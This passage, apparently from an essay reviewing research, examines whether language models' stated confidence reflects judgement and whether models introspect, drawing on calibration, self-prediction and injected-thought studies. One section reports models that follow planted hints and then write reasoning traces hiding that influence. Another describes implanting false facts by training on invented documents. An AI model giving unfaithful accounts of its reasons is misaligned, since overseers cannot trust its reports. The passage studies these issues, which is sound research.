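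But the comparison with people doesn't show that models judge. We treat people's incoherence as a lapse because we have other grounds for thinking that they weigh reasons, and whether models do is what's in dispute. Passing a coherence test is also limited evidence of judgement. All seven models were almost perfectly coherent when Potash's problems stated every number and did not involve a chain of linked claims, but arithmetic alone could produce that result. The problems that described the evidence in words are more informative, because each model had to choose its own figures in separate conversations, without access to its answers in the others. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 did well on many of these too, which is hard to explain if each figure is a separate habit of speech.

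### Whether reasoning improves the report

If a model's confidence can be a judgement, it should improve when the model reasons at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with counterparts that answer without extended reasoning, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons, and their calibration improved as their reasoning went on.

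The ablations, in which the researchers removed one ingredient at a time, are more informative than the comparison itself. Calibration got significantly worse without the parts of the trace where the model explored alternatives or went back on an earlier step. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of this slower style of thinking. The content of the trace therefore mattered, but an associationist could reply that in human writing, "wait, let me check that" tends to come before a more cautious conclusion, so the phrase could lower the stated confidence by itself. An experimenter could test this by inserting into the trace either hesitation without any reason for it or a good objection in a confident tone.

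Longer reasoning does not seem to make models' answers more coherent. In Potash's study, the two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900 and was persistently inconsistent on a few problems. When one wording of a question prompted a model to reason for longer than another wording did, its answers were no more coherent.

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) fitted the same mathematical model of decision-making to people and language models. Written reasoning made the language models more like people in how they accumulated evidence and turned beliefs into choices, but they still differed from people in how they gathered information. Someone who reasoned this way would weigh the two latitudes sensibly once she had them, but might not think to look them up. Reasoning can also lead a model in different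 directions on different occasions, as the sampled reasoning did in Smolin and Wilder's experiment.

### Whether the trace contains the reasons that moved the answer

A reasoning trace can improve the confidence figure without revealing what produced it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), both cited by Freedman and Toni, planted hints in questions, such as a remark that the user thought a certain answer was right. Models often switched to the suggested answer, then wrote a trace that justified it on other grounds without mentioning the hint.

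Suppose a user mentions in passing that she has always thought of Vladivostok as further north. The model might lower its confidence from 85% to 60% and say this was because it could have misremembered a latitude. That would be a good reason for caution, but the user's remark would have caused the drop. Other parts of a reasoning trace can still affect the model's confidence even when the trace omits one influence. The latitudes, for example, might account for the remaining 60%.

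Freedman and Toni compare models' stated reasons with their choices. They had models choose between two options, each with four features rated low, medium or high. A drug, for example, had ratings for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking it. After each choice, the model named the feature that had mattered most. The researchers then used 400 other problems to work out how much each feature actually influenced the model's choices.

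Suppose a model's choices imply a weight of 1.0 for safety and 1.5 for efficacy. Drug A is two levels better on safety, drug B is one level better on efficacy, and they are otherwise equal. Safety contributes 2.0 in favour of A and efficacy 1.5 in favour of B, so the model should tend to choose A because of safety. If it chooses A but gives efficacy as the reason, its stated reason is wrong.

The weights predicted 80.4% of new choices, so the models' decisions followed a stable pattern. The stated reason matched the feature that best explained the choice only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches occurred when two features had almost equal weight. When one feature clearly outweighed the others, the models named it in all but 11% of cases. They almost never named an irrelevant feature such as packaging symmetry.

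When the feature the model named differed from the one the weights indicated, Freedman and Toni tested both by removing each from the problem. Removing the feature the weights indicated changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the feature the model named. So the models' reports were partly right about what influenced their choices, but an observer with a record of those choices did better.

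In all three kinds of problem, extended reasoning improved the match between stated and inferred reasons for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3 14B. The match was worse with reasoning for Ministral 3 in all three, but that comparison involved two separately trained versions of the model, so reasoning may not be the cause. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have a weak, local form of the beliefs that Schwitzgebel describes. This supports the dispositional view more than the view that models judge, because the models were more reliable in following a pattern of choices than in identifying their reasons for those choices.

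### Vouching for a claim

Someone who gives a reason for a claim usually vouches for the reason. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves could be true, but speakers who assert the first half present themselves as believing it, and the second half denies that belief. A model that says "Venice lies further north, but I give that 10%" would be making nearly the same mistake.

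Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models' ratings reflect this. Most models rated such sentences as more sensible than outright contradictions and less sensible than ordinary remarks, as people do. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so not asserting it, the models accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often with reasoning and 40 points more often without. This change had much less effect on ordinary sentences.

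To examine how the models reached these verdicts, Zheng and colleagues asked each model what Robin might say in various situations, and separately what situation Robin might be in if she said a particular sentence. In one case, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but cannot bring herself to believe it. Most of the models from three of the four families predicted that she would never say "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is". Yet when given that sentence, the same models counted this as a situation she might be in. Letting the models reason made such mismatches more common. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in their reasoning traces more than 89% of the time.

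So the models appear to remember the paradox from philosophy and apply a rule, rather than work out what Robin's words commit her to. Zheng and colleagues do not treat the traces as proof of this. Applying a remembered rule to an unfamiliar sentence is also a kind of reasoning, and a philosophy student would probably do the same. The experiment shows that a model can know the rules for expressing a belief and apply them inconsistently. A model might likewise know that someone who is 85% sure should accept certain bets, yet say it is 85% sure without being committed to accepting them itself.

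### Implanted facts under scrutiny

Another way to test whether a model's claims respond to reasons is to give it a false claim and see whether it notices. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) compared several ways of doing this, including instructions in the prompt, direct edits to the weights, and further training on invented documents that take the claim for granted. It tested whether the model used the claim in related reasoning, whether it stood by the claim when challenged or asked to examine it critically, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true claims.

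Prompts and direct edits had shallow effects. Training on invented documents often led the model to treat a claim much like ordinary knowledge and to maintain it after scrutinizing it, but the model tended to abandon falsehoods that contradicted basic facts about the world.

This difference makes sense if a model scrutinizes a claim by checking it against everything else it has learned. Training a model to place Venice at 41° north, about four degrees too far south, would conflict with few of its other beliefs. Training it to place Venice inside the Arctic Circle would conflict with what it has learned about Italy, gondolas and summer crowds. A person who has read many books that repeat the same small error would also have little reason to doubt it. So if a plausible falsehood survives scrutiny, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores reasons, since it may have had no reason to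 reject the claim. It does limit what users can learn by asking "are you sure?", because even a genuine check may find nothing wrong.

### What a single message can change

These experiments bear on premise A2 of the association argument, which holds that only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a model's transitions. Gemma's confidence changed after one message, with its weights fixed, and it changed more when the adviser was more accurate. In another version of the latitude task, Kumaran and colleagues invented cities with arbitrary four-letter names and listed 400 latitudes in the prompt. Gemma answered 76% of the questions correctly, although training could not have linked those names to those latitudes.

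Neither result looks like extinction or counterconditioning, so A2 is doubtful unless its defenders insist that a reason must be a belief stored in the weights. They can still say that the message acted as a new cue, which fits Gemma's reaction to worthless advice rather well but fits the graded response to better advisers less well. The strongest test of the associative view would be an experiment in which swapping two latitudes reverses the answer. The test with invented cities is weaker because finding a latitude in a list is easier than comparing two.

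## Whether a model has special access to its own states

Someone who has watched a model answer hundreds of geography questions could probably guess that it will report about 85% confidence in the answer "Venice", because the question looks moderately hard and the model usually gives a figure in the eighties for such questions. The model might arrive at the figure in the same way, from how the question looks and what it has learned about how models perform. Its report could then be accurate without being introspection, which requires a report to be based on the internal state it describes.

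Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either the model's own internal activity as it read the question or the activity of a different model reading the same question. In mathematics, and for two of the three main models on factual questions, the other model's activity was about as useful. But any two models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions, so a sign that one would succeed was usually a sign that the other would too. When the researchers kept only the questions where only one of the two models was right, a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and still had none in mathematics.

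That difference makes sense because anyone can see how hard a mathematics problem is by reading it, but reading the question about Venice doesn't reveal whether a particular model has stored the city's latitude. The model might still not use this private information when it states its confidence.

### What counts as introspection

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, which other people would have to do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) does not explicitly require privileged access, but sets four other conditions. The table adds privileged access to those four.

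| Condition | What it requires | How a stated 85% could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report describes the internal state correctly | The model's internal state favours Venice only slightly |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different report | The model writes "85%" after every question of this type |
| Internality | The state affects the report directly, not through text the model has written | The model notices hedges in its own trace and infers that it is unsure |
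| Privileged access | The model does better than an outsider could with no more computation | Another model predicts the figure equally well from the question |
| Representation of the state as its own | The model registers that it is in the state, and reports that | Uncertainty makes "85" more probable, but nothing in the model represents it as uncertainty |

The last condition is the hardest to test. In Lindsey's example, an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model answers that it is thinking about love. The answer is accurate and was caused by the stimulation, but the model may just have begun a natural sentence and then produced the word the stimulation was forcing on it.

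Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, defend a less demanding definition of introspection, which requires only that a report be accurate and that the state it describes helped to cause it. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then correctly judges whether its sampling temperature is high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that by this definition a patient who reads a thermometer is introspecting her fever. They asked four models to write either a factual or a "crazy" sentence. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a "crazy" sentence. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

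The objection to the definition is good, but temperature is an odd state to test. The sampling program applies it after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model can detect it only from the resulting text. A model could fail this test and still have access to its own uncertainty.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's predictions about itself with those of a second model trained on the first model's behaviour. A typical question was what the second letter of the model's answer would be if it were asked to continue a list of animals. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned each model on facts of this kind about itself, fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first, and then tested both on new tasks.

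Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. More training did not close the gap.

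The models also got better at predicting the probabilities of their answers, although the training had included only each model's most likely behaviour. For example, if a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter with a probability of 70%. The training reduced Llama's average error on such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 after training on another model. When further fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's behaviour, without any questions about itself, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

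This is good evidence of privileged access, at least after training. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of the answer it would give to a question about a mountain might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". But a model could simulate itself without representing its own state, just as a traveller can predict what she would say about Venice and Vladivostok by considering the question and seeing what she answers.

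Self-simulation would also explain why the models could not predict features of longer answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. This result is relevant to confidence because a model that knew which answers it was unsure of should know which ones it would give up.

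Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models that had no special training. They measured the probability each model gave to the two sentences in a pair, one grammatical and one not, and asked the model which was better English. If a model's judgements drew on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. The researchers found no such effect. It was also absent in a second experiment, where the models chose which of two words better continued a text, even when the text was nonsense and had no right continuation.

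The comparison controls for similarity between models more carefully than Binder and colleagues did, but its questions were about English rather than the model. A person asked which of two sentences is better thinks about the sentences and has no reason to consider how likely she is to say them. The result shows that a model's judgements about language are not readings of its own probabilities. It does not show whether the model could report those probabilities if it were trained to.

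Other comparisons give mixed evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models that gave the same answers, even when those models are stronger. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which covers twelve models and nine benchmarks, reports that models' broad descriptions of themselves are generic. Both findings could be true, because an explanation of one answer may draw on whatever produced that answer, while a broad self-description has to cover many situations outside the model's current context.

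### Injected thoughts

In a comparison test, nobody knows which internal state the model should report. Lindsey avoided this by putting a known state into the model. To get a direction for "dust", for example, he recorded the model's activity after "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The text was the same with or without an injection, so the model could not get the answer from it.

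Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it named the concept. With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and it never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it more agreeable.

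Lindsey also tested whether models can tell what they meant to say. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as its own if he had also injected the concept of bread into its activity before that word. So its answer depended partly on its earlier activity, not only on whether the word fitted the conversation.

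These successes meet the conditions of accuracy, grounding and internality, but they are rare, and Lindsey regards the evidence for the last condition in the table as indirect. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two very large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3 235B detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". It seems to have detected that something was unusual without identifying what it was. That might be enough for a confidence rating, which has to convey how uncertain the model is but not what it is uncertain about.

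*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that the models may not be detecting changes to their own states. In Lindsey's design, something odd was also happening in every trial with an injection. Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a certain word. When the only choices were an injected thought or no interference, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought. When they could also choose interference through the text, Llama performed close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

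These models evidently could not tell where an unusual state had come from, but they may still have been aware of the state. Telling a model that it is obsessed with a word presumably changes its internal activity too, and a dizzy passenger knows that she is dizzy even if she cannot tell whether the boat or the wine is the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could be ignorant of a state's origin. They also point out that detecting injections would prove little, because a simple alarm triggered by high internal activity could do so without representing anything about itself.

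Singh and colleagues also criticise the experiment in which Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had models predict how strongly an answer was present in the models' internal activity. Singh and colleagues trained probes on only the input codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The probes were right 50% to 57% of the time, compared with 42% to 54% for the models. The models could therefore have been responding to something as simple as how common the names were, so the experiment is no longer good evidence of privileged access.

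### How a model reports an injection

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced how such reports arise. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions in a prompt, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own earlier output as a clue. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the positions. Guessing a position would be right 10% of the time.

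| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The results in the first column are inflated because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a preliminary test. The results also depended on the labels. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

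Two small groups of attention heads accounted for much of the models' ability to report an injection's position. Zou and colleagues call one group gate heads, because changing their output changed whether the model reported any position. One or two router heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. In one test, the researchers copied the gate heads' output from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' output from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run 38% to 40% of the time and the position from the gate heads' run 3% to 5% of the time. When the gate heads' output came from a run without an injection, the models often answered "none", even if the router heads' output came from a run with one.

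This mechanism is more selective than Singh and colleagues' simple alarm. Models located random disturbances of the same size less often than chance. The concepts they located well caused only slightly larger changes than the others, but the gate heads detected those changes much better. Zou and colleagues therefore see no conflict between detecting an anomaly and introspecting, as long as the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into a word. Someone who thinks introspection requires a model to represent the state as its own could reply that two groups of heads might pass on "something happened at position six" without representing it as a fact about the model.

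Locating an injection may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a disturbance into OLMo 3 32B at one of nine sentences. The model's developers have published weights from every stage of training. When the weights were still random, a probe found the right sentence 37% of the time, against 11% for guessing. Early in training the probe reached 98%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of base training, the model's answers were right 90% of the time. An injection thus leaves a trace that a probe can detect even in an untrained network. A model that learns to report this trace need not have learned to inspect anything else about itself.

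### When the question changes the state

Injections are artificial, and most people who want to know about a model's state ask it for a rating. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested such ratings for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They had eight open models each hold 100 ten-turn conversations, and trained probes to measure the four states. After each turn, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9. They compared its rating with the probe's readings during its previous reply and as it began to answer the rating question.

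A rise of one standard deviation in the earlier reading was associated with a rise of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state, and the same rise in the later reading with 0.09 to 0.33. The question had moved the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of an ordinary reply, and a question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. Steering changed the ratings as expected in 25 of 32 pairings of model and state, which showed that the ratings do depend on these internal directions. But the rating was more closely related to its own state than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 pairings.

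Asking a model how interested it is cannot alter the activity at earlier tokens, but it puts the model into a new state, which the rating mostly reflects. The rating may therefore reflect an internal state and still reveal little about the conversation so far. Stated confidence may reveal more about the model's earlier state, because Gemma's confidence ratings drew on an evaluation it had stored before it processed the request. Martorell and Bianchi did not test confidence.

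### Reports that share a source with decisions

If a report is grounded in the process it describes, the two should rely on some of the same parts of the network. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested this by training Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Each character had weights on five features. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care more about a washing machine's noise than its price. The training examples contained only the choices, not the weights.

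Early in training, the model already chose well, and the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights. But when the researchers asked for the weights directly, its answers had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights implied by its choices. Later, the correlation had risen to 0.92 for its choices and 0.83 for its reports, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

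Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose about equally well, but only one reported its weights accurately. The researchers estimated how much each component contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means the two patterns are identical, the similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. Choosing and reporting both relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, while choosing relied most on layer 49 in the others. Accurate reports therefore seem to use some of the information that guides the choices, and an investigator could detect this without checking whether the reports are true.

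This is good evidence of grounding, but the reports were about Samsa rather than the model. A shop assistant who has learned that Samsa hates noise can use that knowledge to pick his washing machine and describe his tastes without examining her own mind. A report that draws on the same source as the decision could therefore come from introspection or from ordinary knowledge of Samsa.

### How much of this concerns confidence

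Most of these experiments are about hypothetical answers, grammar, injected concepts, moods and learned preferences. Ashuach and colleagues come closer to the question of confidence, because they studied whether an answer would be right. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, recorded how confident eight models were in their reports about changes to their internal activity. In two of them, this confidence predicted whether the report was correct, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.59. The model with the lower score, GLM-4 9B, reported a change in 6 of 90 trials with an intervention and 4 of 88 without one, so its reports barely distinguished the two, even though its confidence weakly predicted whether they were correct.

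The swaps inside Gemma 3 27B are more informative about stated confidence than anything in this section. They changed the rating while the text stayed the same, and the model wrote no reasoning, so the rating was both grounded and internal. The swaps do not test privileged access, which would require having another model rate the same answers. They also do not show that Gemma represented the evaluation as its own.

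A model's confidence may be useful even if the model doesn't meet these conditions. A person can say how sure she is about Venice by considering the two cities, and Singh and colleagues distinguish this transparent kind of self-knowledge from the kind they tested. A model that compared the cities' latitudes, 45.4° and 43.1°, and allowed for the usual rate of error could reach a sound 85% without representing any state of its own. Another model could then predict that figure by reasoning from the same evidence.

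Access to its own states would help a model mainly in setting the allowance for error. A model with information only about how often models misremember latitudes would make the same allowance for every city. To allow more for a city whose latitude it has stored badly, it would have to be sensitive to the quality of that memory. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activity had an advantage in this respect. The sensitivity might be very simple. A weakly stored latitude could just have less influence on the figure, without the model representing that its memory was weak.
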